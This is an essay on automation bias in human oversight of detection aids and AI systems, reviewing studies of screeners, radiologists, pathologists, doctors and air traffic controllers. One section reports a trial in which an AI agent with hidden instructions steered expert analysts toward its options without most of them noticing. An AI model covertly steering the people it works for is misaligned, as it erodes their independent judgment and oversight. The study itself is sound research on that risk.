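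Research on automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on automated advice, gives some idea of how much accuracy people lose when an aid is wrong. *Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2011) screened 13,821 papers and reviewed 74, with a focus on health care. It found that wrong advice from clinical decision aids increased the risk of a wrong decision by 26 percent. Clinicians who would otherwise be wrong in 20 percent of cases would then be wrong in about 25 percent, a loss of 5 points. An aid that was right 70 percent of the time could make up for this by improving accuracy by just over 2 points whenever it was right. This is consistent with the review's observation that most studies found better overall performance with such aids.

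A newer estimate is much larger. *A Systematic Review of Artificial Intelligence and Automation Bias in Radiology* (2026), a conference poster, pooled five studies and reported an odds ratio of 4.89 for following incorrect AI advice, with a 95 percent interval from 2.14 to 11.18. An odds ratio of 4.89 would raise a 20 percent error rate to 55 percent, and the ends of the interval would raise it to 35 and 74 percent.

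The most extreme result in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, comes from a mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. According to the review, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 percent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 percent.

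These falls overstate the damage from wrong suggestions if right suggestions improved the readings. They compare readings made with wrong advice to readings made with right advice, rather than to unaided readings, so they include both the gain from right advice (g) and the loss from wrong advice (l).

How often people agree with wrong advice can also mislead, because people sometimes make the same mistake on their own. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a randomised experiment from 2026, measured this. When the AI's suggestion was wrong, physicians' first diagnosis matched it in 57 percent of consultations if they could see the suggestion and in 40 percent if they could not. The advice may therefore account for only about 17 of the 57 percentage points, and that difference was not statistically significant.

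Reviews of automation bias also look only for over-reliance, which is one of two ways to misuse an aid. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a 2026 review of 57 studies, found ten that described over-reliance or related biases. Other studies described clinicians who dismissed alerts, or who lost trust in an AI after seeing it make mistakes even though it was performing as well as expected. Clinicians who disregard an aid in this way get little benefit from its correct advice, though its errors also do them little harm.

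## Tests with professional screeners, doctors and other experts

Most of the experiments described so far used students and online volunteers, who had usually never done the task before. Professionals know what a bomb or a tumour looks like and have been trained to care about missing one. They should be better at noticing when an aid is wrong, if the test material resembles what they see at work.

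Even realistic tests are partly artificial. In the 2025 experiment by Huegli and colleagues, certified screeners worked at their own airport, on paid time, with images of real bags and a time limit that many airports use. But 24 percent of the images contained a prohibited article, compared with 2 to 4 percent at a checkpoint that runs its own tests, and screeners faced no consequences for missing a bomb. They also knew they were in an experiment, though this matters less for screeners than for doctors, because screeners are tested with projected threats every working day.

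Because bombs were so common, 60 percent of the alarms were true, a far higher share than at work. Screeners are therefore probably more willing to act on alarms in the simulator than at the checkpoint.

### Screeners who ignore true alarms

Professionals can also show the cry-wolf effect. In *Automation reliability, human–machine system performance, and operator compliance*, 122 airport screeners worked with simulated explosives detectors that differed in accuracy, d′ and PPV. Where screeners performed well unaided, they were confident and the detector helped only slightly, but a detector with a high d′ helped a lot where they performed less well and were less confident.

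When the aid had a false alarm rate of 20 percent and only 30 percent of its alarms were true (a PPV of 0.3), screeners ignored about half of the true alarms on difficult targets. This was probably a mistake. A screener who can't tell from the image whether an alarm is true should send the bag to be searched if a missed bomb is at least 2.3 times as bad as a needless search (0.7 divided by 0.3). Some screeners may have thought they could tell, since a well-hidden bomb looks like a harmless object.

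In 2022, Huegli and colleagues made the images harder still by hiding bombs inside laptops and other electronic devices, such as kettles and conference phones. One group of screeners viewed the devices in separate trays without a detector. Two other groups had a detector, and one viewed the devices in trays while the other viewed them inside packed bags. The detector helped screeners find more bombs when the devices were in trays, but screeners who viewed packed bags ignored many alarms and missed many bombs.

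Screeners also missed most of the bombs that set off no alarm, and Huegli and colleagues concluded that they had relied too much on the detector. The evidence for this is limited because no group inspected packed bags without a detector, so we don't know how many of those bombs screeners would have found on their own. Each screener also saw only 16 bombs, four of which the detector missed.

Screeners who wrongly ignore an alarm and screeners who wrongly rely on the detector's silence both click "OK" on a bag that contains a bomb. Someone who can't see the bomb and knows that bombs are rare will make both errors without having any particular attitude toward the detector, even though the first error seems to show too little trust in it and the second too much.

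### Alarms in the wrong place

A detector that marks part of an image can miscue, an error that a simple alarm can't make. In a miscue, the detector marks a harmless object while the real target is somewhere else in the same image. At a checkpoint, an explosives detector might put a red frame around a block of cheese in a bag that also contains a knife. The bag needs to be searched, but the frame draws attention away from the knife.

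In 2025, Huegli and colleagues tested the effect of miscues on three groups of screeners. Each group used a detector that caught 48 of 64 bombs and made 32 wrong alarms. Only the location of the wrong alarms differed between the groups.

| Group | True alarms on bombs | Wrong alarms on harmless bags | Wrong alarms on bags with a gun | Wrong alarms on bags with a knife |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms only | 48 | 32 | 0 | 0 |
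| Miscues only | 48 | 0 | 16 | 16 |
| Both | 48 | 16 | 8 | 8 |

The three groups found 90 to 93 percent of the bombs, well above the detector's 75 percent. Even if they accepted every true alarm, they must have found at least 60 percent of the bombs the detector missed. This is much better than the result with the packed electronics, and it suggests that screeners can make up for a detector's misses when the bombs are recognisable.

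For knives, however, both groups with miscues had detection rates about 8 percentage points lower than the group without miscues. The effect was smaller and less consistent for guns, which are larger and vary less in shape.

The loss is surprising for the group that saw only miscues, because every alarm it received was on a bag containing a prohibited item. A screener who noticed this could have treated a frame around a harmless object as proof of a weapon elsewhere in the bag. Huegli and colleagues suggest that screeners may instead have stopped searching once they had dealt with the frame. Response times did not differ reliably between the groups, so there is no direct evidence that screeners cut their searches short.

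The size of the loss is also hard to explain by distraction alone. In the miscues-only group, half of the knives were in images with a misplaced frame, so if those frames caused the whole 8-point loss, detection fell by about 16 points on those knives. In the mixed group, only a quarter of the knives were in such images, so the same overall loss would require a fall of about 32 points on them. Either unpredictable errors made the mixed group search less well in general, or chance exaggerated the difference.

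The scoring method may explain some of the missed knives. A knife counted as found only if the screener clicked on it, so a screener who rejected the bag because of the misplaced frame got no credit. At an airport, that bag would have gone to a colleague for a search. But screeners recognised many of the miscues, which limits how often they can have rejected a bag for this reason.

Huegli and colleagues also excluded seven screeners with unusually low detection rates. This is common in experiments, but an airport's actual results include its weakest screeners.

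Earlier experiments had found larger effects. In Goh, Wiegmann and Madhavan (2005), students looking for knives in black-and-white X-ray images missed most of them when the aid marked the wrong place. Huegli and colleagues summarise Alberdi and colleagues (2004) and Kunar and colleagues (2017) as finding that people looking for breast cancer in mammograms benefited more from an aid's prompts when these marked the cancer than when they marked something else. Huegli and colleagues expect miscues to do more harm at real checkpoints than in their simulator, because people are more likely to miss rare targets.

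### Screeners and students with the same aid

Few experiments have compared professionals with beginners. In *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage*, Chavaillaz, Schwaninger and colleagues (2019) had 30 certified screeners and 30 students look for guns and knives in greyscale images, half of which contained a weapon. Half of each group had an aid that was right 75 percent of the time. It always gave an alert when a weapon was present, and its errors were split equally between false alarms and miscues. Participants knew only that the aid might sometimes fail, and they could switch it off.

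The aid raised the students' d′ from 1.15 to 1.49 but left the screeners' almost unchanged, at 2.29 without it and 2.33 with it. Yet the screeners seemed to follow it more. They rejected 76 percent of the bags with an alarm, compared with 58 percent for the students, and accepted 96 percent of the bags without one, compared with 88 percent. Chavaillaz and colleagues had expected the screeners to follow it less. They suggest that experts are better at judging an aid's reliability and use the aid to confirm what they already think.

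A simpler explanation is that the screeners agreed with the aid more often because they were right more often. The published averages are enough to estimate how often each group would have agreed with the aid without seeing it. Eighty percent of the aid's alarms were on bags that contained a weapon, and the aid never missed a weapon.

| | Screeners | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Bags with an alarm rejected, if unaware of the aid | 62% | 41% |
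| Bags with an alarm rejected, with the aid | 76% | 58% |
| Bags without an alarm accepted, if unaware of the aid | 94% | 89% |
| Bags without an alarm accepted, with the aid | 96% | 88% |
| Right answers without the aid | 85% | 68% |
| Right answers with the aid | 87% | 76% |
| Right answers from copying the aid | 88% | 88% |
| Right answers with ideal use of the aid | 94% | 89% |

(Only the rates of rejecting and accepting bags with the aid are published figures. The others are rough calculations from group averages, and a "right answer" means the right verdict on the bag, wherever the weapon was.)

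Alarms thus changed the screeners' responses by about 14 percentage points and the students' by about 17, so the experiment provides no evidence that experts deferred more. Both groups underused the aid. The students could have gained another 12 points by copying it, while the screeners already did about as well as the aid and could improve only by combining its results with their own judgment. Both groups should ideally have accepted every bag that raised no alarm, but nobody had told them that the aid was always right when it gave no alarm.

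Three of the 15 screeners who had the aid never switched it on. This lowers the average benefit for screeners. The compliance and reliance figures exclude these three, so those figures describe only the screeners who were willing to use the aid.

### Pathologists and time pressure

A red frame is easy to dismiss if there is plainly nothing inside it, but pathologists often have to make judgments that are harder to verify. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts, most with more than 15 years' experience, to estimate what percentage of the cells in an image were tumour cells. Laboratories need this figure because a genetic test can miss a mutation if the sample contains too few tumour cells. Counting takes too long, so pathologists usually estimate by eye.

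The experts judged 20 images alone, then judged them again two weeks later with an AI's estimate on the screen. In each round, half of the images had a ten-second time limit. The AI was a working system with realistic faults. It was very accurate on about half of the images but made substantial errors on the rest.

With the AI, the experts' average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without time pressure, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. Rosbach and colleagues also counted how often the AI led experts to move their estimates across the threshold of 25 percent tumour cells, the minimum for one common test. In 67 of 560 judgments, the experts crossed this threshold to agree with the AI. Of these changes, 29 corrected a mistake and 38 replaced a correct judgment with a wrong one.

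So the AI improved the estimates on average, but the experts who switched sides were wrong to do so more often (38 cases) than they were right (29 cases). The 38 cases are the source of the study's main figure, that 7 percent of consultations overturned a correct judgment. That is a percentage of all consultations, including those in which the AI was right and could not have misled anyone, so the risk was higher when the AI was wrong. But people who estimate the same image twice, two weeks apart, will sometimes land on different sides of a line without any advice. No group repeated the task without AI, so some of the 38 reversals and 29 corrections may have had nothing to do with it.

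Time pressure did not make reversals more common, with 19 under the countdown and 19 without it. The wrong answers were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points under pressure, compared with 19.4 without it. Rosbach and colleagues take this as a sign that pressure makes automation bias more severe, but chance could easily produce a gap of that size, given 19 cases on each side and a wide spread of errors.

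The evidence is better that the experts relied more on the AI when they were rushed. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the AI) to 1 (adopting its estimate), their average rose from 0.48 without the countdown to 0.54 with it. This may be a reasonable adjustment rather than a bias, because the countdown raised the experts' average error without the AI from 13.6 to 15.3 points. Someone combining two independent estimates should weight each in inverse proportion to its squared error, so if 0.48 was the right weight without the countdown, 0.54 would be the right weight with it.

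Earlier findings on time pressure conflict. Rosbach and colleagues cite one study in which it made people depend on automation more and another in which it made them depend on it less. Hurried supervisors may depend on an aid more because they have no time to check the evidence, or less because they have no time to read what the aid shows. Pressure in a hospital also usually comes from a long list of waiting cases rather than a ten-second countdown.

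More experienced pathologists gave the AI less weight. Each step up in experience, from under 5 years to 5–10, 10–15 and over 15, lowered the score by about 0.06. Pathologists who were more confident in their unaided estimates also gave it slightly less weight. But the analysis covers good and bad advice together, so it doesn't show whether experienced pathologists were better at recognising the AI's mistakes or just changed their minds less.

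### Doctors who could see the results

The pathologists never learned whether the AI had been right, but doctors sometimes find out by seeing whether their patients recover. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested whether doctors would use such evidence to discover that an AI was useless.

Doctors recruited online, 105 for one experiment and 118 for another, treated 60 fictitious patients with a rare disease. An AI had labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as hardly sensitive. The doctors decided whether to give each patient the drug and immediately saw whether the patient recovered. The labels were uninformative because both groups of patients recovered at the same rate. The drug worked in the first experiment but had no effect in the second.

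| | Drug works | Drug does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who recover with the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Patients who recover without it | 20% | 70% |
| "Highly sensitive" patients given the drug | 89% | 78% |
| "Hardly sensitive" patients given the drug | 56% | 37% |
| Judged effectiveness for "highly sensitive" patients | 70 | 68 |
| Judged effectiveness for "hardly sensitive" patients | 51 | 47 |
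| Correct answer on the same 0–100 scale | 50 | 0 |

The doctors followed the labels throughout and still believed in them at the end. In the first experiment, about five more of the 30 "hardly sensitive" patients failed to recover than would have if the doctors had treated both groups alike.

However, the evidence against the labels was weaker than it looks. A typical doctor in the first experiment treated about 27 patients with one label and 17 with the other. Recovery rates in two groups of that size will often differ by 14 percentage points or more even when the true rates are identical, so a doctor who began by trusting the AI had little reason to stop believing in a modest difference. The doctors weakened the evidence themselves by withholding the drug from "hardly sensitive" patients, which gave up the chance to learn how well it worked for them. Similarly, a supervisor who stops checking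 the cases an aid doesn't flag gives up the chance to learn how often it misses something.

The doctors in the second experiment believed that a useless drug worked, and a lack of evidence can't excuse their mistake. Doctors' ratings for "highly sensitive" patients were almost the same in both experiments, and close to the 70 percent recovery rate among treated patients. Many doctors seem to have reported how often treated patients recovered without comparing them with untreated patients.

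Vinas and colleagues had found the same pattern among the general public, so a medical qualification seems to give little protection against it. But the disease and the drug were invented, and the doctors saw nothing about each patient apart from the label. They couldn't use most of what they knew, because they had no X-ray or heart sound to judge for themselves. Vinas and colleagues also did not tell them how well the AI had been tested, and suggest that most of the doctors probably assumed it had been validated.

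Doctors in the heart-sound trial had their own evidence but still accepted many wrong answers from a failing AI. Asking them to judge first did not help. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, however, describes research in which physicians deferred more when they saw the AI's recommendation before making their own judgment, especially if it came with an explanation written by a language model. The order may matter more when the AI gives a persuasive explanation than when it only answers "normal" or "abnormal".

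### How much reviewers differ

Averages for doctors or screeners don't show the large differences between individuals. Dobolyi, Greenspan and colleagues (2026) studied such differences in face recognition in *The influence of face recognition ability and race*. Police forces and other users of facial recognition software commonly have a person confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

According to CU Boulder Today's *Think a human reviewer can catch an AI mistake?* (2026), nearly 4,000 people took a standard test of face recognition, and their scores varied widely. Dobolyi and colleagues then compared people's judgments of facial similarity with those of six commercial and open-source systems. The people with the highest scores agreed most with the systems. Dobolyi concluded that adding a person does not by itself solve the problem of machine error, because the average person may be no better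 than the system. He said an organisation needs "a measure of how good a person is at this task".

Participants did not review the systems' verdicts, so the study can't show who would catch more errors. It would not necessarily be the best recognisers. A reviewer is most useful when they make different mistakes from the machine, and people whose judgements resemble the machine's may be fooled by the same pairs. High agreement could mean that both are usually right or that they make the same mistakes. To choose reviewers well, an organisation would have to test them on cases that the system gets wrong.

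### Choices without one right answer

Unlike the questions in the studies above, some choices professionals make have no correct answer. In October 2026, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, researchers at the AI company Anthropic, published *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, a trial of how an AI agent (a program that carries out work as well as giving advice) influences such choices. They had 50 specialists in causal inference (working out from data what causes what) analyse whether a fictional farming cooperative should expand or end an advice programme.

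The analysis involved four decisions, such as how to measure productivity and which statistical method to use. Each had two defensible options, and a coin flip determined which one the agent would favour. The German news site KIberblick, in *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), reports that the agent had hidden instructions to argue for its option honestly, without falsifying data, and to give way if the data clearly supported the other option.

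The analysts chose the agent's favoured option 86 percent of the time. If the agent had had no influence, the figure would have been 50 percent. Afterwards, more than half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they justified their choices, 77 percent repeated arguments the agent had made, but only 15 percent mentioned the agent.

The 86 percent is not directly comparable with the 76 percent of alarms that screeners followed in the experiment by Chavaillaz and colleagues, because a screener who follows a true alarm may have seen the gun anyway. A coin flip decided the agent's side, so an analyst's own preference could match it only by chance. The agent's support made an option 72 percentage points more likely to win (86 minus 14), whereas an alarm moved the screeners by about 14 points.

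The larger effect does not show that analysts are more gullible than screeners, because Herdağdelen and colleagues chose decisions where the evidence lies near the crossing point of the two bell curves in signal detection theory. There, even a small influence can decide the answer. A red frame would have a similar effect on bags that a screener found completely ambiguous. When both options are defensible, following the agent is also a reasonable way to save time, and it isn't over-reliance in the usual sense because there is no wrong advice to reject. For the same reason, the analysts could not learn from later results that they should have chosen differently.

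Indifference is not the whole explanation, because analysts who had already taken a side were 53 percentage points more likely to switch if the agent disagreed with them than if it agreed. Herdağdelen and colleagues could not tell how many of those who switched had been persuaded and how many had merely gone along with the agent.

The harm from deferring appears only when the decisions are added up. The agent's four coin flips alone predicted 82 percent of the analysts' final recommendations, while always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61 percent of the time. This analysis was exploratory, and the agent's lean on the recommendation itself had no statistically reliable effect. A cooperative that hired an expert for their judgment would have received something closer to a coin toss. If many teams used an agent with the same leanings, their matching conclusions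 could also be mistaken for independent confirmation.

*AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that neither research experience, education nor self-rated expertise reliably reduced the agent's influence. The trial had 50 participants, so it could have missed a moderate effect. The article also reports serious errors of method or code in 55 percent of analyses done without AI and 6 percent of those done with it. The analysts may therefore have rightly trusted the agent with programming, where answers can be right or wrong, and then extended the same trust to matters of judgment.

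### When expertise protects

Expertise seems to protect people from an aid's errors when it lets them judge the case without the aid. Screeners found most of the visible bombs that their detector missed and recognised many misplaced frames. Expertise helped less when the bomb was hidden in a laptop inside a packed bag, and the doctors who had only a label to go on did no better than laypeople. A job title is therefore a rough guide to how well someone can judge a particular case unaided.

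More experienced pathologists gave the aid less weight, which was right if their own estimates were better. In that case, less experienced pathologists should give the same aid more weight, but they would look more gullible on any measure that counts only how far people move towards its advice.

This also helps explain why studies of students tend to report that people underuse aids, while studies of doctors report that doctors defer to aids too much. The two kinds of study often measure different things. An example is the person discussed earlier, who has a d′ of 2 and an 85 percent accurate aid, and who shifts their criterion about half as far as they should.

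| | Right answers |
|---|---|
| Alone | 84% |
| When the aid is right | 92% |
| When the aid is wrong | 73% |
| Overall with the aid | 89% |
| Overall with ideal use of the aid | 91% |

A researcher could correctly report disuse by comparing this person with an ideal supervisor, or automation bias by looking only at the cases where the aid was wrong. In those cases, the bad advice raised the error rate from 16 to 27 percent. The remedy for either problem would make the other worse.

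But some of the difference is real. The students in the dot experiments ignored good advice from an aid that was right 93 percent of the time, while the doctors in the heart-sound trial and in the experiments by Vinas and colleagues followed advice that had become useless or always had been. Both groups seem to have given the aid moderate weight, which was too little for a very good aid and too much for a worthless one. The doctors in the heart-sound trial also had less chance to find out how good the aid was, because they were given a misleading accuracy figure and no feedback.

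Nobody has yet given professionals and students the same good and bad aids, with the same information about each, on a task both groups can do. It is therefore hard to tell how much of the doctors' deference comes from being doctors and how much from the way the experimenters presented the AI.

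## Deployed systems and accidents

Records from working systems come from people who face real consequences, whereas even professional screeners know that missing a bomb in a simulator will hurt nobody. These people also see signals only as often as they really occur, and may have used the aid for months or years. But the records are harder to interpret than experiments. It is often impossible to tell whether an alarm was true, because the supervisor's response changes what happens next. If a controller turns an aircraft after an alert and it passes safely, the alert may have prevented a collision or may have been unnecessary. Signals that both the aid and the supervisor miss may never come to light. Few organisations keep a comparable group working without the aid.

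### Conflict alerts in air traffic control

A US air traffic controller gets a conflict alert when the radar system predicts that two aircraft will soon come closer together than the rules allow. Managers at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) asked for a study after several incidents in which controllers did not seem to respond properly to alerts. Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai (2007), in *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control*, matched 607 conflict alerts with recordings of what controllers said to pilots and to each other.

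At en-route centres, which handle aircraft between airports, controllers took no recorded action on 62 percent of the alerts. At facilities near airports, the figure was 44 percent. None of these cases led to an operational error, such as aircraft coming too close together. Where controllers did act, 67 percent of the aircraft had received the response before the alert appeared. Allendoerfer and colleagues combined these figures to estimate the share of en-route alerts that gave controllers no useful information:

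0.62 + 0.38 × 0.67 = 0.87

An alert can be useless in this sense and still be correct, as when a controller has already spotted a real conflict and turned one of the aircraft. Many other alerts concerned flights that needed no action. Of the aircraft in en-route conflict alerts, 52 percent were in a special category, such as military aircraft in reserved airspace or training flights with manoeuvres agreed in advance. A year later, in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008) gave only the lower figures of 62 and 44 percent as their estimates of unnecessary conflict alerts.

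Allendoerfer and colleagues also compared their estimate with the 70 percent threshold from pooled experiments, and concluded that the alerts would have to become dramatically more reliable before anyone could say that they significantly help controllers. This comparison doesn't work, because the threshold is for how often an aid is right, while their estimate is of how often it gives the controller new information. Alerts that are redundant 87 percent of the time could still be well worth having for the other 13 percent.

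The proportion of alerts classified as false also varies widely. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, examined 497 alerts at five US facilities and classified 47 percent as false. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers’ situation awareness* (2024) reports that expert reviewers classified as false 313 of 315 alerts from a West African system over 11 months.

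Wickens and colleagues looked for a cry-wolf effect in controllers, like the one false alarms had produced in the busy drone pilots. Controllers at facilities with more false alerts did not ignore more true alerts or respond to them later, and aircraft did not lose separation more often at those facilities. Controllers often acted before the alert, as in the FAA study.

The most likely reason is that controllers watch the traffic whether or not an alert sounds. A drone pilot had to look away from other work to check an alarm, but a controller's main work is watching the radar display, which shows the evidence for the alert. The students in the chemical plant experiment also ignored hardly any alarms when they had time to check them and could do so quickly, even if nine in ten were false. The controllers' behaviour therefore conflicts only with experiments in which checking was impossible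 or took people away from another task. Controllers also have more reason to check than students do, because they have far more to lose from a miss.

However, comparing five facilities is a weak test. A facility with many false alerts might also have more experienced controllers, which could hide a cry-wolf effect. The study may also not be independent of the earlier FAA study. Wickens commented on the FAA analysis, and both studies used five en-route or similar facilities, so they may share some recordings.

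When a controller's first response in the recordings came after the alert, the median delay was 78 seconds for warning a pilot about other traffic and 88 seconds for giving an instruction such as a turn. Allendoerfer and colleagues think controllers usually wait to see how a situation develops, since changing a flight path creates work and may cause new conflicts. A long delay may therefore reflect a judgement about the aircraft rather than distrust of the alert, though in a laboratory it would look like a cry-wolf effect.

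These data provide little information about the rare failures that prompted the study. Allendoerfer and colleagues checked 1,573 conflict alerts against the FAA's database of operational errors and found no match. The true error rate could still be as high as about one in 500 alerts (when no errors are observed, the 95 percent upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of cases).

### Mammography aids in everyday use

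In medicine, researchers can sometimes find out later whether a signal was present. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) linked 625,625 screening mammograms to US cancer registries, which showed whether each woman was diagnosed with breast cancer within the following year. The 271 radiologists had read about four-fifths of the mammograms using software that marked suspicious areas.

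| | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers caught | 85.3% | 87.3% |
| Women without cancer called back | 8.4% | 8.6% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| Effective d′ | 2.43 | 2.51 |

(The values of d′ are calculated from the first two rows.)

Lehman and colleagues detected no difference between mammograms read with the aid and those read without it. But the 107 radiologists who worked both ways caught a smaller share of cancers with the aid (83.3 percent) than without it (89.6 percent). They may have relied too much on the aid and overlooked cancers it had not marked. The paper cites an experiment in which radiologists were less likely to flag a visible lesion if the aid had not marked it. Lehman and colleagues advise caution, however, because this was a subgroup analysis and the mammograms were not randomly assigned. The patients may also have differed, since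 some of these radiologists used the aid at one clinic and not at another.

Many of the earlier, more promising studies tested whether the software could mark known cancers in selected images. In routine screening, the radiologist also has to dismiss the marks on healthy tissue. Lehman and colleagues calculate that even if the aid raised the share of cancers caught by a fifth, the most optimistic assumption, it would find one additional cancer per 1,000 women and make 2,000 to 4,000 false marks. Radiologists who gave each mark much weight would call back most healthy women. The low base rate of cancer justifies giving the marks almost no weight, but then radiologists would gain almost nothing from them.

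The software spread anyway. In 2001, radiologists used it for fewer than 5 percent of US screening mammograms. Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, raised its payment for using the software in 2002, and by 2008 radiologists used it for 74 percent of Medicare patients' screening mammograms.

A newer AI system in Germany issues far fewer alarms. In Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues' *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (2025), radiologists first read each mammogram without alarms. If they judged it unsuspicious but the AI classified it as highly suspicious, an alarm marked the suspicious location, and they could accept or reject it. Among 260,739 women in the AI group, the alarm appeared 2,233 times, or about once in 117 examinations.

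Radiologists accepted 1,077 of these alerts, and 204 of the women had cancer. They rejected the other 1,156, or 52 percent. If every rejection was correct, 9 percent of all the alerts were true. If the rejected alerts were true as often as the accepted ones, the figure is 19 percent, and the radiologists overruled the AI on about 220 women with cancer. Eisemann and colleagues don't yet know which figure is closer, and plan to follow the women for two to three years. Without such follow-up, a record of overrides can't show whether the radiologists used good judgement or made a serious mistake.

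After statistical adjustment, the detection rate was 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the AI and 5.7 without it, a gain of 17.6 percent, and slightly fewer women had to return for further tests. The unadjusted rates were 6.4 and 6.0, so more than half of the estimated gain depends on the adjustment being right. Adjusting was reasonable because radiologists chose for each examination whether to use the AI viewer. Some used it mainly for mammograms that the AI had already labelled normal and switched to their usual software for the rest, partly because that software could enlarge all four views at once. This left the AI group with fewer women who had cancer.

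How often the alarms appeared may not fully explain the difference between the two studies, because they used different generations of software and, in Germany, two radiologists read every mammogram. The second radiologist might also have caught some of the 204 cancers without the alert. Still, an alert that is correct at least one time in eleven gives a radiologist much better reason to look again than a mark that leads to an extra cancer being found once in thousands of times.

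### Drug alerts and the meaning of an override

Hospital prescribing software warns doctors when a drug might interact with another the patient takes. Doctors dismiss most of these warnings. *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024) pooled 16 articles and put the override rate at 90 percent. O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025), in *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, reviewed 44 studies and reported a rate of 79.8 percent, with individual studies ranging from 55.4 to 95.7 percent.

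True override rates may be even higher, because logs that record only a doctor's first response to an alert can count overrides as compliance. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses* found that many doctors who had apparently accepted an alert later entered the same prescription again.

Overrides are not always mistakes. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies, most of which had pharmacists or physicians judge overrides against patient records and guidelines. The share of overrides judged appropriate ranged from 63 to 100 percent for drug-allergy alerts and from 0 to 95 percent for drug-interaction alerts. Two of the studies show how much the same kind of alert can differ between settings.

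| Per 100 interaction alerts | Intensive care | Outpatients |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 8 | 40 |
| Overridden, judged appropriate | 75 | 7 |
| Overridden, judged inappropriate | 17 | 53 |

(These are rough calculations from the published override and appropriateness rates.)

The intensive care doctors overrode 92 percent of alerts, compared with 60 percent for the outpatient doctors, but made far fewer inappropriate overrides. At most a quarter of the intensive care alerts warranted changing the prescription, while over 90 percent of the outpatient alerts could have. Part of the difference may come from how overrides were judged, because each study wrote its own criteria. Reviewers within a study usually agreed closely with each other, but they might not have agreed with reviewers in other studies.

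The most common reason doctors gave for overriding an interaction alert was that they would monitor the patient. Monitoring can be a sensible response to a real risk, and in that case the alert may have helped even though the log records an override. That reason can also be the quickest option to click. Five of the 23 studies examined harm, and all five reported more adverse drug events after inappropriate overrides.

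Doctors seem to use what they know about the patient when deciding whether to override an alert. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers 2,361 alerts about patients whose genes make them slow to break down certain painkillers. Doctors overrode 37 percent of these alerts, a much lower share than is usual for interaction alerts. The published counts imply that they overrode 60 percent when the patient had an earlier prescription for such a painkiller and only 4 percent when the patient did not. They also overrode fewer alerts for patients with the more severe genetic variant. However, having taken a drug before without obvious trouble doesn't prove that it is safe.

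### A stethoscope that doctors stopped using

At work, people may never start using a detection aid, and a doctor who doesn't use one receives no alerts to override. In experiments, participants get the aid's verdict whether they want it or not, or can at most switch the aid off.

Kelshiker, Bächtiger and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 205 UK general practices to receive AI stethoscopes and training or to carry on as usual (*Triple cardiovascular disease detection with an artificial intelligence-enabled stethoscope (TRICORDER)*). The device records heart sounds and electrical signals for 15 seconds and indicates whether the patient may have heart failure, an irregular rhythm or valve disease. After a year, practices with the device had diagnosed no more heart failure than the others (rate ratio 0.94, 95 percent interval 0.86 to 1.02).

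By then, 70 percent of the practices had stopped using the stethoscope or used it infrequently, according to the British Heart Foundation's *AI stethoscope can detect three heart conditions in 15 seconds*. The 972 doctors and other clinicians who used it made 12,725 recordings, an average of 13 each. In Medcalf's *AI-enabled stethoscopes show promise for improving diagnosis of cardiovascular conditions*, Kelshiker attributes the low use to the extra steps the device added to appointments and its poor fit with electronic patient records.

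Distrust of the device's verdicts seems a less likely reason. About a third of the patients it flagged for heart failure had the condition, which is respectable for a device used only to decide who gets a blood test and a scan, and much higher than the PPV of the older mammography marks. Kelshiker's explanation also fits better with the behaviour of the German radiologists, who likewise changed software for reasons that had little to do with the AI's accuracy.

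The trial's investigators argue that the stethoscope works when doctors use it. Patients examined with it were 2.33 times as likely to be diagnosed with heart failure as similar patients examined without it. But this comparison was not randomised, because the trial's protocol, published under the same title, let clinicians decide when to use the stethoscope. They would naturally use it when they already suspected heart trouble.

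A rough calculation suggests that low use may not fully explain the result. The practices with the device recorded 1,342 new cases of heart failure. If the true effect were a 2 percent increase, the top of the trial's interval, the device would have added about 30 diagnoses in a year, or roughly one per 400 recordings. An aid that more than doubled detection among patients with symptoms would probably have added more. The device may instead have brought forward or confirmed diagnoses that doctors would have made anyway.

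### The Patriot shootdowns

Accident investigations give more detail about single cases than any log does, but they cover only cases that ended badly. On 23 March 2003, in the first days of the Iraq war, a US Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet returning to base, killing both crew members. Patriot is a ground-based missile system whose computer classifies the objects its radar tracks.

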